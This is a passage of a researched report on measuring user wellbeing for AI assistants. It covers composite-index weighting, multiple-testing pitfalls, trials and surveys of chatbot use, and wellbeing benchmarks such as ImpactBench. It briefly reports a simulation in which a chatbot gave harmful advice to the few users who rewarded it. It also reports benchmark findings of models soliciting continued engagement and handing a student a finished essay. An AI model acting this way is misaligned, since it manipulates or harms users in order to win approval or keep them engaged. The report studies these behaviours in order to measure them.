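
The switch to the geometric mean also lowered the implicit price that the index put on a year of life in poor countries, which was already low under the old formula. UNDP apparently didn't intend this. Any index that combines income with life expectancy implies such a price, namely the extra income that would keep the index constant if people lived one year less. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated the price under the new formula for each country. It was about $9,000 in the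 richest countries and 51 cents in Zimbabwe. A policy that shortened Zimbabweans' life expectancy by a year and raised each person's annual income by 52 cents would therefore have improved the country's score.

It happens because multiplication makes each component worth less when the others are low. Zimbabwe's income score was so close to zero that even a large improvement in health could hardly raise the product. The same happens when a company calculates a geometric mean for each user. Raising social contact from 0.2 to 0.3 adds about 0.07 to the index of someone who scores 0.9 on everything else, but only about 0.01 for someone who scores 0.1. A company trying to maximise the total would therefore gain more by increasing social contact for users who are otherwise doing well than for those who are doing badly.

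Fleurbaey replies that a year of life is better for a person when she spends it in good conditions, so an index of her wellbeing should reflect that. The special claim of people who are badly off should enter at the next step, when someone combines different people's scores. That answers the objection in principle, but UNDP only lists countries' scores and leaves out the next step, as Fleurbaey acknowledges. A company that simply averaged its users' scores would also give no special weight to those who are badly off.

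### Where weights come from

The most common way to combine indicators is to weight them equally. UNDP says it uses equal weights on the assumption that all human beings value health, education and income equally. This assumption is simple but almost certainly false. Equal weighting also makes the result depend on how many questions cover each topic. In a dashboard with three questions about mood and one about friends, mood makes up three quarters of the total.

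Experts can choose the weights instead. The World Bank did this when it rated the policies of poor countries to help decide who got its cheapest loans. In 2011 its index put 68% of the weight on the quality of government and 24% on three other groups of policies combined. Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, recalculated the loans with equal weights. Although the two indices had a correlation of 0.96, the choice of weights changed the loan by at least a fifth for 31 of the 77 countries, because the lending formula magnified small differences.

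Another approach, which Burger and colleagues favour, is to get the weights from data on life satisfaction. *Life satisfaction and sustainability* argues for this because people are the only experts on how good their own circumstances feel, and they take everything into account when they rate their satisfaction. Researchers can then use regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much each condition contributes while holding the others constant. If a 0.1 increase in social contact goes with 0.06 more points of life satisfaction, and the same increase in learning goes with 0.02 more, social contact gets three times the weight of learning.

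Those estimates can easily mislead, because people who are unhappy for other reasons may stop seeing friends, which would make friends look more important than they are. The weights will also miss whatever the life-satisfaction question misses, such as some of people's concern for their families. Ravallion points out, in discussing regressions of this kind, that once researchers have an outcome they trust enough to set the weights, they can use that outcome and discard the index. A company might still want the index as an early warning, since friendships can weaken well before life satisfaction falls.

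### Asking people to choose

The fourth source of weights is people's own choices between imagined lives. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, by Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014), is the fullest attempt to use them. The researchers drew on works of philosophy, psychology and economics to list 136 aspects of life that might make it go well, from health and sleep to "equality of opportunity in your nation". They then surveyed Americans online and analysed the answers of 4,608 of them.

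Each person saw 30 pairs of options that would differ for the next four years, some of them personal decisions and others national policies to vote on. One option might offer slightly more of one aspect and the other much more of another, with everything else equal. For each pair, a computer randomly picked two, three, four or six aspects and the size of the differences. This randomisation made it possible to estimate how strongly each aspect affected people's preferences. The highest coefficient for the personal choices, 0.46, means that moving that aspect from "much higher" in one option to "much higher" in the other shifted people's preference by 46% of the whole scale.

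These are some of the results for personal choices, out of 108 ranked aspects:

| Aspect | Rank |
|---|---|
| The overall well-being of you and your family | 1 |
| The happiness of your family | 2 |
| Your health | 3 |
| Being a good, moral person and living by your values | 4 |
| Your financial security | 6 |
| Your life satisfaction | 11 |
| How much of the time you feel happy | 31 |
| Not feeling anxious | 92 |

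Life satisfaction did well, but a dashboard with no other subjective measure would miss several things people wanted at least as much. Anxiety, which Britain's statistics office asks about in one of its four questions, came near the bottom. When people voted on policies for the whole country, freedom of choice rose from ninth place to first. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* adds that participants cared much less about knowledge and skills than the Human Development Index's weights suggest. If chatbot users feel the same, giving learning a quarter of the total is too much.

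Social status and power over others came last, with coefficients close to zero or negative. Because people put effort into getting both, Benjamin and colleagues suspect that participants described the preferences they would like to have. They don't see this as entirely a defect, because the preferences people endorse on reflection may be a better guide to their wellbeing than the ones they act on. This is the same distinction as between a user's considered and impulsive sides. Still, the choices were hypothetical, the participants were not a representative sample, and the main results pool everyone's answers as if they all had the same priorities. The team considers its method a first step, and UCLA Anderson Review reports that the team's list of aspects has since grown to more than 2,000.

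Any fixed set of weights has a further limit, because the weights describe how people would trade small amounts of each good, starting from the lives they have now. An evening with friends is worth more to someone with few friends, so the right weight on social contact rises as a person loses friends. Benjamin and colleagues show that this makes large rises in the index harder to interpret than large falls. If people prefer balanced lives to lopsided ones, a fall of any size means the person is worse off, but after a large rise she could be better or worse off.

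Users who move from version B to version A are in the second position. Even if equal weights were right for them when they scored 0.6 on everything, the rise from 0.60 to 0.65 doesn't show that they have gained. Their social contact has fallen by two thirds, so someone would have to ask them again how much they want company.

People's weights also differ. Fleurbaey shows that an index can use each person's own weights and still allow comparisons, as long as each person's weights add up to one. Everyone would give version B 0.6, because its four scores are all 0.6. A woman who gives social contact 40% of the weight and splits the rest evenly would give A 0.56, while a student who gives it 10% would give A 0.74. Each number is the level at which a life with four equal scores would seem to that person just as good as the one being rated.

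### Arbitrary weights and unspoken ones

Ravallion, who ran the World Bank's research department, uses the term "mashup indices" for composite indices whose makers are free to choose both the components and the weights. One example is *Newsweek*'s 2010 list of the world's best countries, which put Finland first. When Ravallion put all the weight on health, Finland fell to 17th. When he put it all on "economic dynamism", China rose from 66th to 13th.

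Readers of a ranking rarely look into the trade-offs that produced it. Ravallion calculated that one widely used poverty index counts preventing a child's death the same as relieving a household of three hardships combined: a dirt floor, cooking with wood, and having no radio, television, telephone, bicycle or car. Its creators had never defended that equivalence, and probably nobody would. Ravallion thinks the components are more useful than the total for most practical purposes, since a government needs to know whether a district is short of money or of clinics. Likewise, a team trying to improve version A needs to know that the problem is social contact.

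But refusing to publish weights doesn't stop people from using them. Benjamin and colleagues observe that most proposals for measuring wellbeing don't specify weights, and that people want summaries so badly that somebody ends up supplying weights anyway, often without saying so. A manager who looks at the dashboard and releases version A has in effect weighted the indicators. If she trades them off at fixed rates and gives equal weight to the three other than social contact, A's index is 0.8 − 0.6*w*, where *w* is the weight on social contact. This exceeds B's 0.6 only when *w* is below one third, so she has put less than a third of the weight on users' contact with other people, perhaps without knowing it.

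That seems a good reply to anyone who thinks a dashboard is neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular set of weights. Ravallion would also keep composite indices, but he wants their makers to reveal the trade-offs and let readers try other weights, as the OECD does on its Better Life Index website. *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness* (Seth and McGillivray, 2018) proposes a systematic way to choose which alternative weights to test. For the two assistants, it would be useful to publish the one-third threshold. People who disagree about whether social contact deserves 10% or 25% of the weight could then see that they agree about the verdict, at least if they accept the arithmetic mean.

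### Averages that hide harm to a few

Every score so far has been an average over users, and an average can rise while some people suffer badly. If an update raises life satisfaction by 0.1 points for 98% of users and lowers it by 2 points for the other 2%, the average goes up by 0.058. With 10 million users, 200,000 people's lives would have become much worse. Williams and colleagues produced this pattern in a simulation where the chatbot gave bad advice only to the few users who rewarded it.

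A company can't directly see who has been harmed, because nobody uses both versions at once. But it can compare the whole spread of answers in the two groups, including the share of people who rate their lives 3 or lower. It can also report results separately for groups it has reason to worry about, such as teenagers or people who were lonely at the start.

A dashboard can hide a second kind of harm even if it reports the spread of every indicator. Say that 10% of users have a low mood and 10% have hardly any friends. These could be two different groups with one problem each, or the same people with both. Fleurbaey considers the second case worse, and Decancq and Lugo note that looking at one indicator at a time can't distinguish the two cases.

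The way to detect it is to score each person first and combine people afterwards, but the obvious formula then gives a perverse answer. Take two users and two indicators:

| | First user: mood, friends | Second user: mood, friends | Geometric mean for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user has both problems | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.90 and 0.30 |
| Each user has one problem | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.52 and 0.52 |

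Average mood is 0.6 in both rows, and so is the average for friends. If the company takes the ordinary average of the two users' scores, the first row scores 0.60 and the second 0.52, so the index is higher when one person has both problems. Taking the geometric mean across users as well produces a tie at 0.52. Fleurbaey shows that an index penalises problems that pile up on the same people only if its aversion to inequality between people is stronger than its preference for balance within each life. Using the lowest user's score as the index meets this condition, and gives 0.30 for the first row and 0.52 for the second.

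### False alarms

Checking more indicators and more groups of users makes a company more likely to notice real harm, but also more likely to see harm where there is none. At the usual 5% significance level, each indicator has a one-in-twenty chance of showing a statistically significant difference even if an update changes nothing. With 20 independent indicators, the chance that none of them shows such a difference is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

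Half of these flukes will look like benefits. A company that tests 20 indicators and announces only the best result has about a 40% chance of finding a nonexistent improvement to advertise. If it also checks each indicator in five separate groups of users, it runs 100 tests, and at least one fluke, whether an apparent benefit or harm, is nearly certain. Indicators such as mood and life satisfaction overlap, so the true chances are somewhat lower, but a fluke may also show up in several related indicators at once and look more convincing.

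The standard correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so that each of 20 indicators is tested at 0.25%. This lowers the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but it also makes real harm harder to detect. A trial large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a particular harm at the usual threshold would have only about a 41% chance at the stricter one. For a safety check, missing a harm could be the worse mistake, because the harm would reach every user, while a false alarm would cause some delay.

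Testing a single composite index avoids the problem of many tests but brings back the difficulties of weighting. Another option is to name two or three main indicators before the trial starts and treat a surprise in any other indicator as a reason to run a second trial with new users. If an apparent harm was a fluke, the same indicator has only a 2.5% chance of showing significant harm again.

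## What studies found when they measured several effects of AI use

As AI assistants spread, it gets harder to find people who have never used one, and a newcomer may not react to a chatbot like someone who has relied on it for two years. Researchers can instead study what happens when existing users stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, randomly assigning them to stop for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

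Few of these people treated ChatGPT as a friend. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. All of them used it for at least 15 minutes a day, so in a company's logs they would look like satisfied customers who used it for work.

These are some of the effects of fourteen days without AI, compared with one day, in standard deviations:

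| Outcome | Effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| How often people met others in person | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

Neither participants' emotional state nor a broader score for psychological wellbeing changed significantly. If OpenAI had asked participants only how they were feeling, it would have seen no sign of any difference.

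About 8% of participants described turning to people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Even practical requests like these can create social contact. Another 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. Most participants noticed smaller changes, and 42% said their social lives had changed little or not at all.

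The result is uncertain, partly because participants knew what they were giving up and some may have expected to become more sociable. In a survey two weeks after the experiment, people from the fourteen-day group reported using AI 0.43 standard deviations less than the others. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the groups. If people overstated how much they had cut down, they may also have overstated the drop in their loneliness, which was 0.16 standard deviations at that point. The records cover only ChatGPT and vary a lot from person to person, so they don't prove that anyone exaggerated.

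Luck could also have played a part. Zhao and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found for loneliness. They had named loneliness in advance as a main outcome and tested it at the usual 5% threshold, which the result met with a p-value of 0.028. (If giving up AI did nothing, luck would produce a difference at least that large about 3% of the time.) Dividing the threshold among their three main outcomes would have lowered it to 1.7%, and the loneliness result would not have met it. The loneliness result two weeks later was still significant after a correction for multiple tests. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26% against 14%), although the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this.

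The paper's abstract lists time spent socialising among the significant increases, but the average difference over the two weeks was not significant. The gap between the groups did grow significantly from day to day. This could mean people need time to rebuild the habit of seeing each other, in which case two weeks is too short to measure the full effect.

The experiment was better at detecting the harms of AI use than its benefits. Working hours hardly changed, but hours don't measure how much people got done. The study also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, and these may be the people AI helps most.

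### Wanting more without gaining more

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how hard a chatbot tried to build a relationship with the user. This let them test the effect of a single feature, which studies that take AI away altogether can't do. They applied a steering vector, an adjustment to the numbers inside the model as it writes, to an open model from Meta. Adding the vector made the chatbot joke, express emotion and claim to have lived through things. Subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. The researchers could add or subtract any amount of the vector, so they tested five doses, as in a drug trial.

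In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomly assigned each person to either discuss personal and emotional matters or debate British policy.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. They rated both kinds about equally helpful throughout.

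People grew more attached to the chatbot as the novelty wore off. Those with a warm version felt sadder than others did when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points over the month, and the difference widened. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, by about 6 points. But people felt less understood by the chatbot as the month went on, and this decline was faster with the warm versions.

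Kirk and colleagues combined standard questions about depression, anxiety and general wellbeing into a measure of emotional health, and questions about loneliness and social ties into a measure of social health. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05. They differed by 0.04 in social health, which could easily be chance. About 1,800 people finished the trial, so this is fairly strong evidence that the chatbot's warmth made little difference to the average person's emotional or social health within a month.

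A company that relied on ratings would release a warm version. Twenty days of ratings would narrow that version's lead but not change the decision, and users' interest in future companionship would strengthen the case for release. Only the health measures show that users grew more attached without any lasting benefit.

Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between "wanting" and "liking", a pattern known from addiction research, in which people crave something they enjoy less and less. They classified 23% of participants as liking the chatbot less over the month while becoming sadder to leave it. That figure is hard to interpret because some people would fall into this group through ordinary variation in their answers. The differences between chatbot versions are more informative. A warm chatbot put about 4 more people per 100 in this group than a cold one did, and a warm chatbot used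 for personal conversations put in about 9 more per 100 than a cold one used for politics.

"Craving" may still be too strong a word. People liked the warm versions more than the cold ones even at the end, and most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. They may just have been sad that something they enjoyed was ending. The conversations were also short and scheduled, so the trial can't show whether warmth would have made people talk longer if they had been free to.

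### Does it help to talk about personal problems?

The topic of conversation had a slightly clearer effect on health than the chatbot's warmth did. People who discussed personal matters came to rely on the chatbot almost 9 points more than those who debated policy, and their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower after four weeks. This probably doesn't mean that the conversations harmed them, because they were about as well after a month as a separate group of about 1,500 people whom Kirk and colleagues followed after a single conversation with the chatbot. The people who debated policy were somewhat better than that group. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the month-long or one-conversation study, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

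Fang and colleagues also randomised conversation topics in their four-week trial for OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Compared with open-ended chat, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. A company that tracked only one of these measures would have discouraged or encouraged personal conversations depending on which one it tracked.

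The two trials' findings on dependence don't strictly contradict each other, because one used open-ended chat as the comparison and the other used a policy debate. In open-ended chat, people may well choose to talk about themselves.

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, heavier users ended up lonelier, socialised less, were more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and reported more problematic use. The agreement between these four measures is more convincing evidence that heavy users were worse off, but not that heavy use was the cause, since an unhappy month could have changed all four.

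In a 2025 trial, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, some of them about a problem with their health, career or relationships. Of those who received advice, 75% later reported following it. But two to three weeks after the conversation, people who had received advice reported no better wellbeing than people who had just had a casual chat. The advice may still have helped, because many other things affect wellbeing over three weeks, and the benefit of one conversation could have been too small or too specific for a wellbeing scale to detect. If someone asked how to treat a bad knee, for example, a question about the knee would be more likely to show whether the advice had worked.

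These trials mostly compare one kind of chatbot conversation with another. The University of British Columbia trial also tested texting with a fellow student, and only that eased loneliness. But its participants were first-year students, who had good reason to want to meet each other, so texting another person might do less for a middle-aged woman with a settled circle of friends.

### How much people use AI, and how deliberately

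Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) surveyed people who were already using Claude instead of running an experiment, which can last only as long as participants will put up with it. It asked 2,192 users in March about their life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships, and 624 of them again in September. Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026) reports that Anthropic also matched their answers to data on how they used Claude.

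*有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (虎嗅网, 2026), a detailed summary in Chinese, reports that time spent on Claude.ai, active days and the number of conversations had almost no correlation with any of the four measures of wellbeing. Even the heaviest 1% of users did not report significantly lower wellbeing, though this group was small. People who spent more time on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with their lives, but this may only be because programmers are well paid.

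Wellbeing was more closely related to how deliberately people used AI. Anthropic asked whether using it was a considered choice and whether people could control how much they used it. Those who scored higher also scored higher on all four measures:

| Measure | Correlation with deliberate use |
|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 |
| Relationships | 0.29 |
| Capability | 0.21 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 |

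Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that the two measures have in common. That share is about 13% for self-knowledge and 3% for life satisfaction.

Part of this may come from the questionnaire. Some people give high marks to everything, and when Anthropic adjusted for that, the correlations with capability and life satisfaction weakened. Those with self-knowledge and relationships were less affected. But the self-knowledge questions included whether people rely on their own judgement when they make decisions. Someone who says yes to that will probably also say that their use of AI is a considered choice, because the two statements are so similar. Usage logs come from outside the questionnaire, so this overlap can't strengthen their correlations. The difference between the results for how much people use AI and how deliberately they use it therefore comes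 partly from how each was measured.

The finding about quantity still matters, because Zhao and colleagues found something similar in their experiment. People who had had their ChatGPT accounts for longer benefited more from giving up AI, but people who had spent more time with AI each day did not. Perhaps the long-time users had gradually stopped asking colleagues for help, regardless of how much time they now spent on ChatGPT each day.

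Between March and September, Claude users became less likely to agree that their use was a considered choice and that they could control it, although their overall deliberateness score did not change significantly. In March, 38% said they sometimes used AI out of habit when they didn't need to.

### Feeling capable

Only one of the four measures, capability, changed significantly over the six months. The average score fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. Among people aged 18 to 24 it fell by 0.27, three times as much.

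The biggest fall in the survey was in whether people felt they were still building up knowledge and skills. Measuring life satisfaction alone would not have shown this, nor would asking people what they had learned. When Anthropic interviewed 535 users about their skills, 80% said they had improved a skill or acquired a new one, and 15% said a skill had got worse. Anthropic suggests that people may have felt their progress slowing, which is compatible with having already learned a lot.

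The interviews also show why self-rated capability is a poor substitute for a test. 虎嗅网 reports that people who had handed a skill over to AI, or lost one, did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others rated theirs. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided but still delivers working software may see no reason to rate herself lower. Of the new skills people described, 69% depended on having AI available, compared with 39% of the improvements to existing skills.

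Circumstances partly determine whether that dependence matters. If AI is always available, software built with its help is as useful as software built without it. Dependence matters more for a student who has to sit an exam alone, or for someone who needs to notice when the AI is wrong. A dashboard could report people's test scores both with and without the assistant. Suppose a user's score with AI rises from 60 to 85 while her score without it falls from 60 to 50. If a survey asked how capable she feels, she would have to combine those two changes into one answer.

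Anthropic gave no such tests and had no comparison group of people who did not use Claude. Capability might also have fallen among non-users, especially young ones, since many of them start a new school or job in September. Only 28% of the original participants took part in September. With four independent measures, there is about a 19% chance that at least one would cross the usual significance threshold by luck.

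The deactivation experiment offers some support. Two weeks after it ended, people who had gone fourteen days without AI felt more competent than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations. But they had not felt significantly more competent at the end of the fourteen days, and successfully giving up anything for two weeks could make people feel competent.

### Companions and the people who choose them

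A correlation near zero can hide groups of users for whom heavier use is linked to opposite outcomes. Two studies of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, suggest that this happens with companionship. The first, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,131 adult users in the United States. Overall, people who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing. But people who used them mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used them intensively or told them a lot about themselves.

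A product team looking at intensity alone would have concluded that more use was better. Asking users why they came would have been of limited help, because only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason, while 51% described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the 237 people who shared their chat histories, 93% had had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Some of these conversations were role-play, and a person can write a love scene with a fictional character without being lonely.

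Self-selection could explain much of the gap in wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 200 have few friends and rate their lives 4 out of 10, while the other 800 have plenty and rate their lives 6. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second use the chatbots for companionship, the companionship users will average 5.1 and everyone else 5.7, even if the chatbots have no effect.

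Researchers can compare people who have similar numbers of friends, which would remove the gap in this example. But they can adjust only for what they asked about, and a survey that counts friends may miss a recent divorce.

If chatbots made up for a lack of friends, having few friends should matter less to the wellbeing of people who used them for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of this. This result is more useful than the simple gap in wellbeing because it concerns a benefit that companionship chatbots are supposed to provide. However, it comes from a single survey, which could have missed a small benefit.

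For the second study in *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used the chatbots intensively at first were more likely to still be using them, and to be using them for companionship. Among the 331 who were still using them, the number who described their chatbots as companions rose from 173 to 217. A company's retention metrics would look good, and they would not distinguish the new companionship users from anyone else.

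This time, intensive use was indirectly associated with lower wellbeing. Chatbot use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later. But heavy users at the start tended to still be heavy users a year later, and heavy use at that point was associated with lower wellbeing, even among people who had started with the same level of wellbeing.

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether time with other people could account for the link. A person whose use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. One standard deviation more time with others went with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the size of this route:

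−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 standard deviations

This is a tiny amount, and the numbers would fit equally well if cause and effect were reversed. Someone who becomes depressed may stop seeing friends and then talk to a chatbot to fill the evenings. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside wellbeing, so they can't tell which came first.

Dropout adds to the uncertainty, because only 37% of the original sample answered the second survey, mostly because the others had left the recruitment platform. Unhappier people were more likely to return, and intensive users were less likely to. The researchers used a statistical correction for this, but no correction can recover the outcomes of users who left for unknown reasons.

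The two Character.AI studies' findings on intensive use therefore seem to conflict. The first study compares different people at one moment, and cheerful, energetic people may do everything more intensively, including using chatbots. The second accounts for people's starting wellbeing, which removes some of this bias, but neither study estimates the effect of an extra hour with a chatbot.

### Small effects and large numbers of users

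When people choose how they use AI, the correlations are often larger than the effects found when researchers assign that use. In the first Character.AI study, people who came mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower on wellbeing than other users. In the experiments, two weeks without AI changed loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, and a month with a warmer chatbot did not measurably change health. These numbers are not directly comparable because the products, measures and periods differ. But this is the pattern to expect if unhappy people seek out chatbots for companionship and the chatbots have little effect in the short run.

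A small average effect can matter when a product has many users. Suppose that 10% of people would be severely lonely without AI, and that using it raises everyone's loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the share above the same cut-off rises to about 11.9%. Among 100 million users, that is 1.9 million more severely lonely people, hardly any of whom could tell that the assistant had contributed. This calculation takes one borderline result at face value and applies it to everyone, so it illustrates why a small effect would matter but doesn't estimate how many people AI has made lonely.

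The studies agree most about contact with other people. Heavier users had less of it in the OpenAI and MIT trial and in the second Character.AI study, and people had more of it when Zhao and colleagues took AI away. Only the Zhao study rules out self-selection. Anthropic's users are a partial exception, since their ratings of their relationships did not change over six months. In interviews with 578 of them, 7% said they now turned to AI instead of asking other people for help, while 10% said AI helped them handle emotions or understand others. These effects could cancel out in an average rating. People could also see a friend less often and still rate the friendship just as highly.

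General measures of mood and wellbeing changed least. Either AI use has little effect on overall wellbeing, or the effects take more than a few weeks to appear. The experiments were too short to distinguish between these explanations, and the longer studies were observational, so they could not isolate the effect of AI use.

| Study | People and design | What the measures showed | Main weakness |
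|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people; four-week trial | Longer daily use went with more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and less socialising | People chose how long to talk |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users; 14 days or 1 day without AI | Loneliness −0.10 SD, more contact in person, no clear change in mood | Participants knew what they had given up |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults; four-week trial | Warm chatbots raised attachment but not emotional or social health | Short conversations on a fixed timetable |
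| UK AI Security Institute | British adults; one 20-minute conversation | 75% reported following advice, with no lasting gain in wellbeing | A very small dose |
| University of British Columbia | 296 students; two-week trial | Texting a person reduced loneliness; a chatbot did no better than a journal | First-year students only |
| Anthropic | 2,192 Claude users; 624 again after six months | Amount of use nearly unrelated to wellbeing; deliberate use related to all four measures; capability fell by 0.09 points out of 5 | No comparison group or skill tests |
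| Zhang and colleagues, first study | 1,131 Character.AI users; one survey | Intensive use went with higher wellbeing, companionship with lower | Self-selection |
| Zhang and colleagues, second study | 1,182 Character.AI users; 439 again after a year | Sustained use went with less time with people and lower wellbeing | 63% did not return |

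## Wellbeing benchmarks and dashboards built for AI

Trials with real users take weeks or months, but a company about to release a new model wants to know sooner whether it is good for people. Most tools built for this are benchmarks, which are sets of test problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers. They show how a model behaves in test conversations, usually without real users. Other tools collect people's reports of their experiences with AI, and a few try to assess people's lives as a whole.

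### How a conversation becomes a score

In October 2025, 80 experts from over 40 institutions met at MIT to design benchmarks for human flourishing. According to MIT Media Lab's *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI*, they came up with 26 categories of risk and 24 of opportunity, covering people's reasoning, their learning, and their emotional and social lives. A year later the lab and its partners released ImpactBench, which breaks concerns like these down into yes-or-no questions about what a model does. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes the procedure:

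1. Experts name a behaviour that someone could spot in a transcript, such as calling the user by a pet name, and researchers mark it as beneficial or harmful.
2. A language model writes three situations that test for the behaviour, each with a teenage and an adult version. A second model adds details about the user, including a hidden aim of tempting the chatbot to fail.
3. Another model plays the user, typos included, and talks to the chatbot over several turns. It raises certain points at set moments so that every chatbot faces the same critical tests.
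4. A judge model reads the whole conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. The chatbot passes if it showed a beneficial behaviour or avoided a harmful one.

The first release tests ten models on 809 behaviours, with six conversations per behaviour for each model, or 48,540 in total. The models showed beneficial behaviours in 68.7% of the tests for them, but avoided harmful ones in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour 16.3% of the time. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Reading the Label on AI* (2026) describes a conversation in which Claude Sonnet 5 first asked a stressed student for their own ideas. A few turns later it supplied a finished essay, which a benchmark that scored only the first reply would have missed.

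The percentages don't show how often these things happen in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to make the models fail. Some results also depend on how strictly the judge reads a definition. In emotional conversations, the models avoided "soliciting continued engagement" 1.7% of the time. Begging the user to stay would clearly count, but a strict judge might also count asking, as a kind friend would, whether the user wanted to say more. MIT Media Lab notes that several definitions are still under review.

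Outside experts checked a sample of the judge's decisions. The majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. But the experts often disagreed with one another. Their agreement ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 depending on the behaviour, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A better judge model can't resolve this disagreement, since there is no settled answer for it to match.

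*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, reports beneficial and harmful behaviours separately and doesn't name a best model. Combining the two scores would require deciding how much each should count. The ten models' scores spanned 15.9 points on being helpful and 38.6 points on avoiding harm, so a ranking based on an equally weighted average would mostly reflect harm avoidance.

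### Flourishing as a single number

Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) developed the Flourishing AI Benchmark for Gloo, a technology company that works with churches and other religious organisations, and describe it in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*. The benchmark gives each model one overall score, based on 1,229 questions on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith.

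Each dimension has three scores. The objective score is the share of factual questions, many of them from existing exams, that the chatbot gets right. For the subjective score, a judge model rates the chatbot's advice on realistic problems. The tangential score comes from judging advice on one dimension by the standards of another. For example, if the chatbot suggests discussing retirement savings with family, the judge for relationships also rates that answer.

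The judge answers 25 weighted yes-or-no questions, such as whether the advice is actionable. The maximum total is 32.5 points, rescaled to 100. A harmful answer loses 100 points, which guarantees a final score of zero. An unhelpful answer that only refers the user elsewhere also gets zero. ImpactBench, by contrast, penalizes models for diagnosing without a clinician's involvement. A model can score well on both by giving useful information and recommending a doctor, but one that only recommends a doctor would score much better on ImpactBench.

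The benchmark combines the three scores with a geometric mean, so a low score in one part drags down the whole. For faith, OpenAI's o3 model scored 74, 43 and 25:

faith score = (74 × 43 × 25)^(1/3) ≈ 43

A second geometric mean, across all seven dimensions, gave o3 an overall score of 72, the highest of the 28 models tested. Without the faith dimension, it would have scored 78. Tyler VanderWeele, the Harvard researcher whose work supplied the other six dimensions, regards religious community as a route to flourishing rather than one of its main components. Gloo and its partners added faith because it is central to many people's lives. Someone who agrees with VanderWeele could reasonably disregard the six points o3 lost because of faith.

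The factual questions are an odd way to measure support for flourishing. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 6% of the questions about character correctly, but the judge gave its advice on character 85 out of 100. Neither score measures whether anyone who followed the advice became a better person.

In the latest results, from Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), the best of 36 models scored 83 or 84. These scores are not directly comparable with o3's 72, because Gloo introduced its current version of the general benchmark in December 2025. Gloo also tested the models on a version built around a Christian worldview, and every model scored lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 79 on the general version and 61 on the Christian one. Both versions are meant to measure support for flourishing, but they are based on different ideas of a good life.

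Scores can also change when nobody has altered the benchmark. Between December and June, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the factual questions about character fell from 83% to 37%. Gloo used the same judge models both times, but found that in June they classified more answers as relevant to faith and meaning. It couldn't explain why, and noted that it doesn't control updates to those models. A difference between this year's score and last year's might therefore reflect a change in the judge models.

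### Good behaviour under bad instructions

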